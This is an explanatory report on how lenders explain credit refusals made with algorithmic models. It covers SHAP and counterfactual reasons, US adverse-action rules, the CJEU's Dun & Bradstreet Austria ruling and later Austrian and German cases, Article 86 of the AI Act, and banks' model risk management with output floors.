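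Even when SHAP tools agree on the reasons for one model's decision, those reasons may change after the lender retrains the model. *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (2025) compared SHAP rankings across different models of credit-card default, using data from Taiwan. The strongest and weakest predictors tended to keep their places, but the rankings of other variables varied widely. According to the paper, a variable with an unstable ranking may be unsuitable as a reason even when it appears near the top. After a routine update, a lender might therefore give an applicant the same main reason but different third and fourth reasons.

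#### One model and two groups of approved applicants

Sudjianto and Burakov isolated the effect of the reference group. They simulated credit records, which let them calculate each person's true risk, and trained a model to refuse the riskiest 20 percent. They repeated the simulation five times, each time with 300,000 records, and examined 400 refused applicants from each run. For each applicant, they calculated Shapley values against two groups of 50 people who had narrowly passed. One group was a random sample, and the other contained those whose records the model treated as most similar to the applicant's.

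In this simulation, switching the reference group changed the main reason for 32 percent of the applicants. Replacing the trained model with the true risk formula, which removes the model's errors, changed it for only about 7 percent.

The researchers describe one simulated applicant in detail, whom they chose because the change was especially large. The applicant had an account more than 90 days overdue and was using 53 percent of a $30,809 credit limit. The contributions below are in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of default to the chance of repayment. A positive number means the factor made the applicant look riskier than the reference group.

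| Factor | Against the random group | Against the similar group |
|---|---|---|
| Late payments | +1.87 | +0.61 |
| Use of revolving credit, such as cards | −0.07 | +1.14 |
| Length of credit history | +0.40 | 0.00 |
| Recent applications for credit | −0.18 | +0.02 |
| Total difference, including two smaller factors | 1.76 | 1.75 |

The random group also used 53 percent of its credit on average, so the applicant's card use did not stand out. Everyone in the similar group had a late payment, but the group used only 27 percent of its credit. A notice based on the random group would list late payments and omit card use, while one based on the similar group would list card use first.

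Both groups consisted of people who had narrowly passed, so even a rule requiring lenders to compare applicants with such people might not settle the reasons. The commentary's example refers to an average over those people, which fits the random group better. A lender that preferred the similar group would have to show that its results were substantially similar, but the two groups produced different main reasons for about a third of the applicants.

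The applicant's oldest account was more than 24 years old, yet its age counted against the application in the comparison with the random group. Sudjianto and Burakov had designed the simulation so that young accounts reduced the risk for people with high card use. The explanation was accurate about the model, but someone with 24 years of credit history would probably think it was a mistake.

#### Reasons that divide a joint effect

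Another disagreement concerns factors that matter only in combination. Shanklin and colleagues examined a method that Nair and colleagues at the bank Wells Fargo proposed in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022). The method groups related inputs and divides among them the difference between the applicant's score and that of an approved reference profile.

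Suppose a short credit history and high utilisation together add 4 units of risk, but neither adds anything alone. The Shapley calculation assigns 2 units to each. Late payments add 3 units and recent credit applications add 2.5, so a notice with two reasons would list those. But correcting the utilisation alone would remove all 4 units, more than correcting either listed factor. If the credit bureau had recorded the applicant's utilisation wrongly, the notice would give her no reason to check it.

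Ranking factors by the effect of changing each one alone would fix this example but fail in others. If a model adds a penalty when either of two problems is present, an applicant with both would still get the penalty after correcting just one. Each problem would therefore be ranked as having no effect, and neither would appear on the notice, although together they caused the penalty.

The same case shows why tests of faithfulness can give conflicting results. Sufficiency, a common test, checks whether the factors in an explanation are enough to produce the result. Comprehensiveness checks whether removing those factors changes the result. An explanation that names only one of the two problems passes the first test, because either problem triggers the penalty, and fails the second, because the penalty remains when only one problem is removed. Shanklin and colleagues prove that these two tests,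 and a third that checks predicted changes in the score, can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. They conclude that a lender has to justify its choice of test by the purpose of the notice. For joint effects, they find arguments on both sides and do not propose a rule.

### The withdrawn circulars

In May 2022 the CFPB published *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) and announced that lenders must give specific and accurate reasons even when they rely on complex algorithms (CFPB, 2022). A model that was too complicated to explain was no excuse. According to Blattner and Spiess, the circular also reminded lenders to validate the accuracy of explanation methods that only approximate a model, but did not specify how.

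The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023–03* (2023) dealt with the sample forms attached to Regulation B, which list common reasons such as "length of employment". Lenders could not tick the closest item if it did not accurately describe their reason.

Neither circular is in force in late 2026. The CFPB withdrew the first on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents, and Shanklin and colleagues report that it withdrew the second in the same general withdrawal. A lender with an opaque model must still give accurate and specific reasons, because that duty comes from the Act and Regulation B. But the CFPB no longer maintains the guidance that explicitly applied the duty to algorithms and told lenders to validate their explanations.

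The agency also amended Regulation B in 2026. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, a law firm's summary, lists three changes that took effect on 21 July. The CFPB removed the "effects test", under which unequal results could make a lending practice discriminatory even without intent. It also narrowed the ban on discouraging applicants and restricted special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups. Shanklin and colleagues confirm that the amendment left in place the notice rules and the ban on treating people differently because of a protected characteristic. The official commentary still contains both examples of how to select reasons.

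Faithful reasons may matter more under the amended regulation. Without the effects test, someone who alleges discrimination under Regulation B has to show different treatment, so the lender's real grounds for the decision become central to the claim. A lender that refused an applicant because of a protected characteristic could conceal this by giving a plausible but unfaithful reason.

### The case for interpretable models

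Some researchers would avoid unfaithful explanations by using only models that people can read. *Explainable AI (XAI) in Credit Scoring*, an online textbook, presents the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin's 2019 argument that the risk of an unfaithful explanation is unacceptable in decisions with serious consequences for consumers, and that lenders should use interpretable models by default.

A less drastic option is to constrain a complex model. Under a monotonic constraint, for example, an additional late payment can never improve an applicant's score. *Comparative Analysis of Machine Learning Credit Risk Model Interpretability* (2021) compared neural networks and tree-based models with and without such constraints, using several methods to generate reasons, including SHAP and the distance from the maximum score. In every case, the unconstrained models produced nonsensical reasons that could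 harm consumers who acted on them, while the constrained models produced logical ones. This suggests that a better explanation method can't produce sensible reasons when the model's behaviour makes no sense to the people it affects.

Lenders who prefer complex models reply that greater accuracy reduces their losses. FinRegLab adds that it can help people with little credit history, who are hard to assess with traditional models. A constraint can also make a model miss a real pattern. For example, both too little and too much credit can be signs of risk, so a model whose risk estimate can only rise or only fall as credit increases will misjudge one of those groups.

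The software company Zest AI (2025) argues that law and science both support its methods of explaining complex models. It attributes the case for "so-called 'interpretable' models" to established companies trying to influence the industry, distinguishes its own technology from faulty post-hoc methods, and cites its own experiment as evidence of accuracy. Because Zest AI sells this technology, its experiment is weaker evidence than a test by outsiders. But the company was also one of seven in Blattner and Spiess's independent study, which found that some tools could identify inputs related to refusals even in complex models.

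The two sides mainly disagree about how much accuracy a lender would lose by using a readable model, and whether validation can make up for not having one. Blattner and Spiess did not assess the value of interpretable models, so their results can't settle the second question.

Interpretable models would solve only part of the problem with reasons. In the scorecard example, anyone could see how many points the applicant had received and why, but the main reason depended on the benchmark. Even if every lender followed Rudin's proposal, they would still have to agree on whom to compare an applicant with and how to group factors into reasons.

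### Who checks the reasons

Lenders do most of the checking themselves. Their developers test the explanation method, and at large banks a separate team reviews the developers' work. FinRegLab describes a test that a lender can run before it uses a model and repeat afterwards. For each refused applicant and each stated reason, the test replaces the relevant inputs with those of an applicant chosen at random from among the best. The refused applicant's score should then improve, and the reason should drop down the list. In the earlier example, replacing the four late-payment measures removes late payments from the list, and utilisation moves to the top with 0.23.

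The lender can also replace the inputs behind unlisted reasons. If one of these changes improves the score more than changing the input behind a listed reason does, the notice may have left out something important. This test would reveal the problem in the Wells Fargo example, where correcting the unlisted utilisation removes 4 units of risk and correcting the listed late payments removes only 3.

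But the test can also reject reasons that the lender selected correctly. Suppose a lender uses the scorecard above, compares applicants with people just above the pass mark, and names utilisation as the main reason. If the best applicants have 80 points on each factor, replacing the refused applicant's utilisation with theirs adds 50 points to her score, and replacing her account age adds 60. Account age now looks more important because the test compares her with the best applicants instead of people just above the pass mark. FinRegLab acknowledges that the test is imperfect, and does not specify what result counts as passing.

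Some lenders also check whether similar applicants receive similar reasons, or use customers' complaints to find errors. Few test the wording of the reasons with customers, according to FinRegLab.

Government examiners can review a lender's notices and procedures. FinRegLab expects them to object when a reason is so vague that an applicant could hardly tell whether it rests on an error. An examiner can spot vagueness by reading the notice, but checking whether a reason is faithful to the model requires access to the model and a suitable test. Blattner and Spiess found that lenders and vendors lacked clear regulatory guidance on choosing and setting up explanation tools, even though the tools' performance varied greatly. They knew of no other public, independent evaluation of commercial tools in the context of consumer lending rules.

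The applicant is the person least able to check the lender's reasons, although she has the strongest interest in their accuracy. If the notice lists high credit utilisation, she can compare her card balances with her credit report and dispute a wrong figure. But she can't run the model with the correct figure, see which group the lender compared her with, or find out which reasons ranked fifth and sixth.

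## Dun and Bradstreet Austria: a court asks for the logic of a credit score

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, entitles a person to ask a company for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision about her. An American lender has to name its principal reasons for refusing credit, but the GDPR does not define "logic", and companies, courts and scholars disagreed about what it covers. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which interprets EU law for national courts, ruled on the question in February 2025, in a dispute over a phone contract that cost €10 a month.

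### A refused phone contract

In the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone operator refused to enter into or extend a contract with a customer, identified as CK, because an automated assessment had found her insufficiently creditworthy. The assessment came from a credit agency now called Dun & Bradstreet Austria.

CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the agency to give her meaningful information about the logic behind her credit score. The agency challenged the order in the Federal Administrative Court, arguing that a trade secret protected everything it had not already told her. The agency had given her a score and said that certain socio-demographic data about her had "equal weighting".

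In October 2019 the court ruled that this was not enough for CK to understand how the agency had arrived at its prediction about her, and that the agency should at least have properly justified withholding the rest. Even if a customer knows that a score gives age and address the same weight, she can't tell which of them lowered her score, because that depends on the values the agency assigned to her age and address.

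The information also appeared to be false. It showed that CK had very good credit standing, although the operator had turned her down for a contract costing €10 a month.

The ruling became final, but the agency told CK nothing more. She asked the City of Vienna to enforce it, and the city refused because it thought the agency had done its duty. CK then went to the Vienna Administrative Court, which had to work out exactly what the agency owed her. It appointed an expert, who listed a minimum:

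- the personal data the agency had used, such as date of birth, address and sex;
- the mathematical formula behind the score;
- the value the agency had assigned to CK for each factor;
- the intervals within which different data receive the same value, as in an age band.

The expert also wanted a list of scores that the agency had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's. CK could have used the list to test the explanation's faithfulness, meaning whether the agency had described its rule correctly. But such a list could contain other people's data and trade secrets, so in February 2022 the Vienna court asked the CJEU how much disclosure the GDPR required.

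### What the agency has to explain

The GDPR mentions "an explanation of the decision" only in recital 71, part of its preamble. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recounts the dispute that followed. One side argued that a recital is not binding, and Selbst and Powles replied in 2017 that the GDPR's binding rights together required explanation in practice.

The CJEU held that Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR, which contains the phrase about logic, gives a person a genuine right to an explanation of an automated decision about her. Article 22 restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. Where such decisions are allowed, she generally has the right to human intervention, to express her view and to contest the result. The judges reasoned that she can't make full use of these rights without understanding the reasons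 for the decision.

The explanation must cover "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her personal data to obtain the result. It must be concise and intelligible, and it must let her understand which of her data the company used. The company has to explain the process even if it is complicated, but neither a complex formula, such as an algorithm, nor a detailed description of every computing step is enough.

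The expert's formula would therefore not have been enough by itself, although a company may still include one in a fuller answer under the judgment. If the Vienna court confirms that the profile behind the refusal differed from the favourable result the agency sent to CK, the agency also has to explain why.

The word "actually" requires the explanation to be faithful, since an account of some other calculation would not describe the procedure that the agency applied. The Vienna court had also asked whether CK must be able to verify that the decision really rested on the information she received. The CJEU did not give her a way to do this, but pointed out that another part of Article 15 lets her check her personal data. She can use that right to find a wrong date of birth, but not to discover that the agency has misdescribed its formula.

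### Who weighs trade secrets

Austrian law generally denied people access to their data if that access would compromise a business or trade secret. The CJEU held that the GDPR rules out such a provision, because access and secrecy must be weighed case by case and a member state can't fix the result in advance.

A company that claims secrecy must now hand the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the customer's and decides how much she may see. Protecting trade secrets should not result in a refusal to tell her anything. Staff of data protection authorities have a duty of professional secrecy. The same procedure applies to other people's data, which would include the list of scores that the expert wanted.

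The company therefore no longer decides for itself what is secret. The authority may also receive enough material to test whether an explanation is faithful, much as a British watchdog privately inspected the benefit-fraud model. But the CJEU did not require such a test. Although the Vienna court had asked whether an authority should independently check that what a company tells its customer is accurate, the CJEU's answer on secrecy covers only how to weigh the interests involved.

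### Analysis: three improvised answers

The CJEU did not rule on SHAP charts or post-decision statistics, and it mentioned counterfactual information only as something a national court could accept. Whether these explanations would be sufficient is therefore unsettled, and the assessment here is analysis. The test case is the invented loan applicant from the beginning, who had a low income, high debts and a late payment, and scored 50 points when she needed 62.

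If the lender sends the applicant a list of attributions such as "Debts 11, late payment 10, income 9", she can see which data counted against her, but not what the numbers measure or whom the lender compared her with. A court could reasonably find the list unintelligible. The lender could fix this by naming the baseline and explaining the figures in plain words. It is harder to show that the list is faithful to the model, because Shapley values divide up a result after the model has produced it and are not steps the model took. A LIME list is harder still to defend, since its order can change with the width of the neighbourhood. A list cut to the top two or four factors, as in an American refusal notice, might also fail to show the applicant which of her data the lender used.

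The lender could give a counterfactual: "With €2,000 less debt, you would have received the loan." This kind of explanation has the best support in the judgment. The CJEU said the Vienna court could find it sufficiently transparent and intelligible to tell CK how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. The lender can also prove the statement by running the model again. But one counterfactual would leave the applicant unaware that the lender had used her late payment. The lender should list all the data it used and give several counterfactuals, including changes that would not have helped.

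The changes can include ones she can't make. A company that wants to give helpful advice will leave out "if you were ten years older", but a customer who wants to contest a decision needs to know that her age decided it.

**Post-decision statistics.** The lender writes: "Of 50 earlier borrowers with a similar score, 20 did not repay." This would almost certainly fail by itself because it does not identify the data the lender used or explain how the lender turned them into a score. As the insurance example showed, two very different models can have identical statistics.

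There is an exception when the statistics are part of the scoring method. If an agency scores each person only by the default rate for her age band and postcode, telling her "We put you in a group in which 12 percent of people did not pay" describes the procedure it applied. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (Górski, 2026) quotes guidelines endorsed by the European Data Protection Board that call for information on how a company builds a profile, "including any statistics used in the analysis". The exception does not cover figures that a team collects afterwards to evaluate its model.

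The lender in the example could satisfy the court most easily by explaining its scorecard:

> We used your income, your debts and your payment record. Everyone starts with 80 points, and we lend at 62 or above. You lost 6 points for income below €35,000, 8 for debts above €10,000, 10 for a late payment and 6 for having both low income and high debts. With debts of €10,000 or less, you would have had 64 points.

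This letter is short and complete, and it describes the model accurately. A lender with an opaque model can't write one like it. The lender would have to combine a list of the data, a plain description of how the model works and a set of tested counterfactuals, and couldn't be sure a court would accept the result.

### What followed in Austria and Germany

Twelve days after the judgment, the Austrian data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), wrote to the trade association for credit agencies. It expected answers to meet a high standard and deal with the individual's case, and said a general description of the scoring procedure would probably not be enough. The authority suggested counterfactual information as one option, told agencies to send it any trade secrets they relied on, and warned that it could fine them.

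The Federal Administrative Court then applied the judgment to a credit agency that denied making automated decisions. PPC Land's *Austrian court mandates greater transparency in automated credit decisions* reports that the court found that calculating a score is an automated decision when other companies rely substantially on the score for their contracts. This follows the CJEU's earlier SCHUFA judgment of December 2023, about a German credit agency. Without that rule, the agency could say it had only supplied a number, and the phone operator could say it didn't know how the agency had calculated it.

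In September 2025 the Datenschutzbehörde went further in a case about a consumer who had applied for a contract online. It prohibited the agency KSV1870 from calculating and passing on his scores for automated decisions without his consent, according to datenschutz notizen's *Automated credit scoring under scrutiny in Europe*. In the decision, which the privacy organisation noyb (2025) published, the authority also found that the agency had failed to tell him about the automated decision-making and the logic behind it.

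Austria's Supreme Administrative Court has since narrowed the right, ruling on 11 June that the mere possibility that a score influenced a decision is not enough (Verwaltungsgerichtshof, 2026). A mail-order company had looked up a man's score in April 2019. Such a company could automatically refuse payment by invoice or instalments after a poor score. The man asked the agency for information in 2021, and the authority and the Federal Administrative Court both sided with him. The Supreme Administrative Court annulled the lower court's ruling because that court had not established that anyone had made a specific automated decision about him, or how it had affected him.

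CK would have less trouble meeting this condition, because an operator had refused her a contract on the basis of her score. Other people may not know whether a score affected the decision in their case. A shop that offers only payment in advance may not tell a customer that it would have let her pay by invoice if her score had been better. To get an explanation from the agency, the customer first needs evidence about the shop's decision, which the shop holds.

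German courts have faced the same problem. In *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall* (2025), the regional court LG Bayreuth presumed that a company that pays for a score relies heavily on it, unless someone proves otherwise. This puts the burden of proof on the businesses, which know how they use the scores. Two months later, in *Automatisiertes Scoringverfahren stellt keine automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall dar* (2025), OLG Nürnberg held, like the Austrian court, that it is not enough that a score might have influenced a decision. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof also ruled that the agency's sale of scores to its customers could not replace a finding about a specific decision. The CJEU may have to return to the subject, since *Vorabentscheidungsersuchen zum automatischen Scoring (Kreditwürdigkeitsprüfung)* (Kellner and Legath, 2025) reported another request for a ruling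 on automated credit scoring in December 2025.

PPC Land's *Statistical credit score inputs fall outside GDPR, Austrian court rules* (2026) reports a second Austrian ruling, dated 11 June 2026, that macroeconomic statistical parameters in a scoring algorithm are not, by themselves, personal data. A person therefore can't demand access to them as her personal data. An agency might still have to describe their role when it explains its procedure, because the right to an explanation covers how the agency used her data to reach the result.

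### Article 86 of the AI Act

The GDPR right applies only to decisions based solely on automated processing. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act has no such condition, so it can also apply when an employee makes the final decision with the help of an AI system. It entitles a person to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision.

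Several conditions limit its scope:

- The decision must rest on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III of the Act, which covers sensitive uses such as employment and education. Article 86 excludes the annex's second category, critical infrastructure.
- The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights.
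- EU or national law can create exceptions.
- The right applies only where EU law does not already provide it elsewhere.

Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) confirms that systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness count as high-risk. But Górski argues that the last condition removes ordinary credit scoring from Article 86, because the EU's 2023 Consumer Credit Directive gives its own right to an explanation. Under that directive, a lender must explain the logic and risks of automated processing even if it is only part of the credit assessment. A phone contract like CK's is probably not a consumer credit agreement, so Article 86 could still apply in a similar case if an employee had made the decision.

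Article 86 also places the duty on the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, which in CK's case would be the phone operator, not the credit agency. If the operator had to explain the score's role in its decision, its customers would gain the kind of evidence that the Verwaltungsgerichtshof requires before an agency has to explain a score.

It is not entirely clear when Article 86 starts to apply. The 2026 amendments moved the rules for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. But SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026) points out that only certain obligations and categories of system received more time, and that the Act's general application date is still 2 August 2026. Article 86 relies on the high-risk rules' list of systems but is in a separate chapter from the main rules. A company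 could therefore argue that the right has no practical effect until December 2027, while an applicant could argue that it already applies. Companies that use such systems would be safer preparing explanations now.

### Do technical explanations deliver the right?

Several legal critics think companies can follow these rules and still leave people without a useful explanation. *An Uninterpretable Right* calls explanation rights a "reassuring but ultimately misleading" response to a mismatch between legal and machine reasoning. CK's case illustrates the mismatch. A faithful explanation of her score might be that people of her age at similar addresses more often fail to pay, but that reason doesn't concern anything she has done.

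#### Explanation or justification

Górski argues that technical explanations alone create a "regulatory fiction" in which a company formally complies with the law but the customer gets nothing she can use. Developers designed these explanation methods to improve their models. In earlier experiments by Górski and colleagues, lawyers saw passages that a program had marked as important but were unsure how to interpret them, because they were used to facts, evidence and chains of argument.

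Górski's alternative borrows a distinction from the philosophy of science between the context of discovery, which is how someone arrives at a conclusion, and the context of justification, which is how they defend it. A judge has to set out the facts, the law and an argument that connects them, but nobody expects her to describe the brain activity or passing thoughts that led to her ruling. Górski wants lenders to justify their decisions in the same way. He adds that a Polish court can't justify a ruling merely by noting that an expert reached that conclusion, and that a bank shouldn't be able to justify a decision merely by citing an outside agency's score.

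This is a good account of what a refused customer needs, but a justification may hide the real grounds for a decision. For example, one based on the loan applicant's income and debts would leave out her late payment. The CJEU guards against this by requiring an explanation of what the company "actually applied", and if the model is opaque, only a technical examination can establish what that was. Górski allows for technical methods as long as a person turns their results into something the customer can act on. The letter should then give a justification that the technical evidence supports.

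#### Can an explanation show that a decision was wrong?

Freiesleben and colleagues make a more precise objection. They accept the lender's own standard of a correct decision, which is to approve an applicant when

p(x) > τ

Here x is the true information about the applicant, p(x) is the real probability that someone with that information will repay, and τ is the lowest probability the lender accepts. By this standard, a lender can correctly refuse somebody who would have repaid. In practice, the lender uses a model to estimate p(x), and its records may not match the true x. A decision can therefore be wrong because of the model or the data.

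Suppose an opaque model refuses an applicant who earns €33,000, and a counterfactual shows that it would have approved her at €33,100. She objects that two such similar people deserve the same decision. Even if she is right, the model's mistake may be the hypothetical approval rather than her refusal. Her objection can also be wrong, because a small difference sometimes matters. A lender can have good reason to treat a 17-year-old differently from an 18-year-old, for example.

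Freiesleben and colleagues prove similar limits for LIME and for Anchors, a method that finds conditions nearly always sufficient for the model's decision in similar cases. For example, Anchors might find that a late payment together with high debts almost always leads to refusal. An applicant could reply that her secure job is sufficient reason to approve her. If she is right, the model makes a mistake on at least one similar applicant, but not necessarily on her.

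The best reply is that a counterfactual can reveal a mistake in the data even if it can't reveal one in the model. The loan applicant's file included €3,000 of debt that she had already repaid. If the lender tells her that she would have received the loan with debts of €10,000 or less, she can send proof that she owes only €9,000. The refusal was therefore wrong under the lender's own rule, and the lender could reject her argument only by rejecting its model.

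Freiesleben and colleagues would agree, since incorrect information is one of their grounds for reversing a decision. They propose letting people choose the alternative inputs to test. This is better than sending whichever counterfactual the lender's program finds, because a letter that mentioned only the applicant's income would not have prompted her to check her debts. They argue that the GDPR may already entitle people to such tests, and to learn whether equally good models give them different results. The CJEU's remark about variations in personal data gives the first claim some support, but the court did not give anyone a right to query a model.

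An explanation can also reveal that a company used information it should not have. The expert in CK's case gave sex as an example of the data behind a factor. If a counterfactual showed that a man with the same record would have received the contract, CK could allege discrimination without proving that the prediction about her was inaccurate. Freiesleben and colleagues leave such ethical objections aside, so their proofs do not count against this use of explanations.

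Other researchers are trying to match methods to legal duties instead of rejecting them all. *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (2026) classifies the Act's requirements by features such as who an explanation is for and what it covers, then ranks methods by their potential to meet them. According to the paper, legal explanations need not be fully personalised and may address an average customer. This makes the task easier for companies, but a ranking of methods can't show that a particular explanation is true of a particular model. The agency had given CK a simple statement about equal weighting that an average customer could read, but it did not explain the refusal.

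## Bank supervision: controls where explanation falls short

The Austrian dispute was about what a company owes the person it has scored, but bank supervisors mainly worry that a faulty model could lose a bank enough money to endanger it. They expect banks to check their models through model risk management, a procedure which assumes that somebody at the bank understands how each model works. When nobody does, a supervisor can forbid the model or accept compensating controls, which are safeguards, such as usage limits or human review, that a bank applies because it can't explain the model well enough.

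### How banks check their models

The US Federal Reserve and two other federal agencies issued *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* in April 2026. It defines model risk as the potential for "adverse financial consequences" from a model. Its counterparts in other countries describe much the same steps for managing this risk.

| Step | What the bank does | What somebody has to understand |
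|---|---|---|
| Inventory | Lists its models, with their uses and risks | What could go wrong with each model |
| Documentation | Records the design, data, assumptions and limitations | Why the developers' choices suit the task |
| Independent validation | Has experts who did not build the model examine its design and results | Whether the design makes sense, even if past results look good |
| Monitoring | Compares the model's output with later events | Which changes in customers or the economy could make the model fail |
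| Audit | Checks that staff carried out the other steps rigorously | Whether the validators' criticism was serious |

Suppose a credit model has learned to treat a recently opened current account as a sign of risk, and the bank plans an offer that will attract thousands of reliable new customers. Validators who know about the pattern can warn the bank before the offer starts. If they know only that the model predicted well last year, the bank will refuse credit to many of the new customers. Its monitoring may never reveal the mistake, because nobody learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid.

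The American agencies accept that validators can't always assess a model's theoretical design. They write that for some models it may be more practical to use "interpretability measures" or compare the model with others. A SHAP chart could therefore form part of a validation, but the agencies set no standard for how faithful to the model it must be.

### The Financial Stability Institute's proposal

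*Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025) examines whether opaque models can meet such rules. The researchers wrote it for the Financial Stability Institute, which is part of the Bank for International Settlements and advises supervisors around the world. The views are their own, not the bank's.

They found no commonly agreed definition of explainability. American regulators defined it as how an AI approach "uses inputs to produce outputs", while Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority asks how well people can understand a model's workings in non-technical terms. A technical chart might meet the American definition but not the British one.

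International rules on models were mostly high-level, and the researchers found only a few national authorities with guidelines on model risk. They reviewed six documents from Canada, Japan, the United Arab Emirates, Britain and the United States. Only a couple mentioned explainability explicitly, but many of the other requirements depended on it. Banks also have to apply stricter checks to riskier models. An opaque model in an important use will probably be rated high-risk and so face the strictest requirements for explanation, despite being among the hardest to explain.

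Models from outside suppliers make this harder. In a 2024 survey by British regulators, about half the firms only partly understood the AI they used, because of third-party models. Under Japan's guidelines, validators could work from the best available information, while under those of the United Arab Emirates, a supplier's model was considered unfit for use if the bank did not fully understand it.

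Pérez-Cruz and colleagues write that explanation techniques can be inaccurate, unstable or misleading, and that there is no universally accepted way to detect this. Even an accurate explanation may be too long to follow. They cite work suggesting that people can understand only about seven rules at once, so a supervisor might not understand a model even if the bank documented it completely.

#### When a bank could use a less explainable model

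For important decisions, the researchers propose that supervisors first ask for an interpretable model, or for several explanation techniques used together. A developer who wanted a more complex model would have to justify it by comparing its performance with a simpler model's in a variety of scenarios.

A supervisor could then waive part of the explainability standard if the complex model performed "unambiguously and significantly better" than simpler ones. The shortfall in explainability would have to be limited, and the supervisor would consider how risky the use was. The bank would also need compensating controls:

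- frequent tests, some by outsiders, of whether the model's output stays consistent under varying conditions;
- continuous monitoring of the output;
- stricter data management and human oversight;
- a circuit breaker, which automatically stops the model in extreme or unexpected situations;
- for uses that could seriously harm the bank or its customers, readiness to withdraw the model as soon as a fault appears.

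A lender's circuit breaker might stop the model if the daily approval rate, normally about 60 percent, falls below 45 percent. This would catch a broken data connection that set every applicant's income to zero, but not an error in a single applicant's recorded debt.

Because a bank sees repayments only on loans it has approved, a credit model could pass the performance test and still be worse than a scorecard at deciding which applicants to refuse. The researchers also set no figure for "significantly better", so each supervisor would have to choose one.

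The proposal may also overstate the trade-off between interpretability and predictive performance. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite a report by Canada's banking supervisor and the Global Risk Institute, which found that complex models do not necessarily predict better than interpretable ones. A bank does not need a waiver if an interpretable model performs just as well.

#### An output floor in figures

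The researchers make a separate case of models that determine how much capital a bank must hold. Capital is the part of a bank's funding that comes from its owners and absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. A bank multiplies each loan by a risk weight, adds up the results to get its risk-weighted assets, and must hold capital equal to at least a set percentage of that total. It can use standard weights or, with its supervisor's permission, calculate weights with its own models. A model that underestimates the risk of loans leaves the bank with too little capital.

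An output floor limits the reduction. If f is the floor, the bank must use

risk-weighted assets = max(model result, f × standard result)

Basel III, the current international agreement on bank capital, sets the floor f at 72.5 percent once countries have fully phased it in. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest a stricter floor for complex AI models but do not specify a percentage. Supervisors could also allow such models only for certain kinds of risk and loans.

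Suppose a small bank has €100 million in loans. Its risk-weighted assets are €80 million under the standard weights and €50 million under its opaque model, and it must hold capital equal to 8 percent of its risk-weighted assets. The 90 percent floor below is an invented example of a stricter floor.

| Rule | Risk-weighted assets | Required capital |
|---|---|---|
| Standard weights | €80 million | €6.40 million |
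| Opaque model, no floor | €50 million | €4.00 million |
| Opaque model, 72.5% floor | €58 million | €4.64 million |
| Opaque model, 90% floor | €72 million | €5.76 million |

If the model is wrong and the standard weights are right, the bank is €2.40 million short without a floor, but only €0.64 million short with the stricter one. If the model is right, the stricter floor makes the bank hold €1.76 million more than it needs. The supervisor doesn't have to know which is right, because the floor limits any shortfall.

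The researchers worry that banning complex models would give banks no incentive to develop better ones, but a 90 percent floor would also remove almost three quarters of the saving.

The floor does not help refused applicants. A refusal creates no loan, so it adds nothing to the bank's risk-weighted assets. A model could therefore wrongly refuse a thousand people without changing any figure in the table.

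### The insurance supervisors' fallback

The International Association of Insurance Supervisors published similar advice in July 2025, which Pérez-Cruz and colleagues summarise. Supervisors should require insurers to explain their AI systems' outcomes meaningfully, especially when those outcomes materially affect customers. An insurer could use only simple systems, or add tools such as Shapley values or LIME to a complex one while recognising the tools' limits. If the risk is high or the tools are inadequate, it could switch to a simpler model.

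When an insurer can't explain a highly complex system as fully as desired, the association's fallback is to adopt and document guardrails, such as better data management, along with human oversight. A system that can't provide enough confidence in unfamiliar conditions should fail safely or pass the case to a person.

Under another of the association's options, the insurer uses the complex model only to challenge and fine-tune a traditional formula, not to make individual decisions. For example, the complex model might show that the formula charges too much for a certain type of van, and an actuary could then correct it. The van's owner would still get a price from a rule that somebody can read to him. This is more useful to the customer than a guardrail, although the insurer gives up whatever accuracy the formula can't reproduce.

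The association also gives a sample explanation for customers, in which driving history had a 40 percent impact on the premium, vehicle type 30 percent and location 20 percent. The sample does not show whether each factor raised or lowered the premium, or from what baseline.

### What finance staff would trade for explainability

Evite, Svetlova and Bucur (2025) studied how people in finance weigh trade-offs such as the proposed exchange of explainability for performance. For *Trade-offs in Financial AI*, they interviewed 20 people between April and November 2025. Most worked for banks, AI vendors or consultancies, in jobs from developer to senior executive. Each ranked accuracy, ease of understanding, compliance, cost and speed, and explained their ranking. The researchers built on Habiba and colleagues' interviews about accuracy and explainability, but they asked about ease of understanding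 because most staff who use a model's output don't need to know how the model works.

Interviewees generally treated accuracy and compliance as preconditions, and some ranked compliance low because they took it for granted. Ease of understanding determined whether colleagues would adopt a system, while cost and speed limited what was practical. Evite and colleagues used the rankings mainly to start a discussion, so they did not publish a count. Readers therefore can't tell from the interviews how many people would make a particular trade-off.

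Some interviewees would accept a loss of performance for a model they could explain. One developer's bank instead kept the accuracy of an opaque model that it used to offer credit cards in Asia, because the model had expanded its credit card base by 40 percent. The model's inputs included how often customers logged in to the bank's app and used cash machines. The business team was used to regression coefficients and did not understand the developer's SHAP plots, so he had to sort the inputs by hand into those with a linear, inverse or complex effect.

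The acceptable delay depended on the work. One project manager could let explanations run overnight during development, but another said nobody would use a customer-service tool that took an hour. Counterfactuals could take a lot of computation because the program has to search a large model for them.

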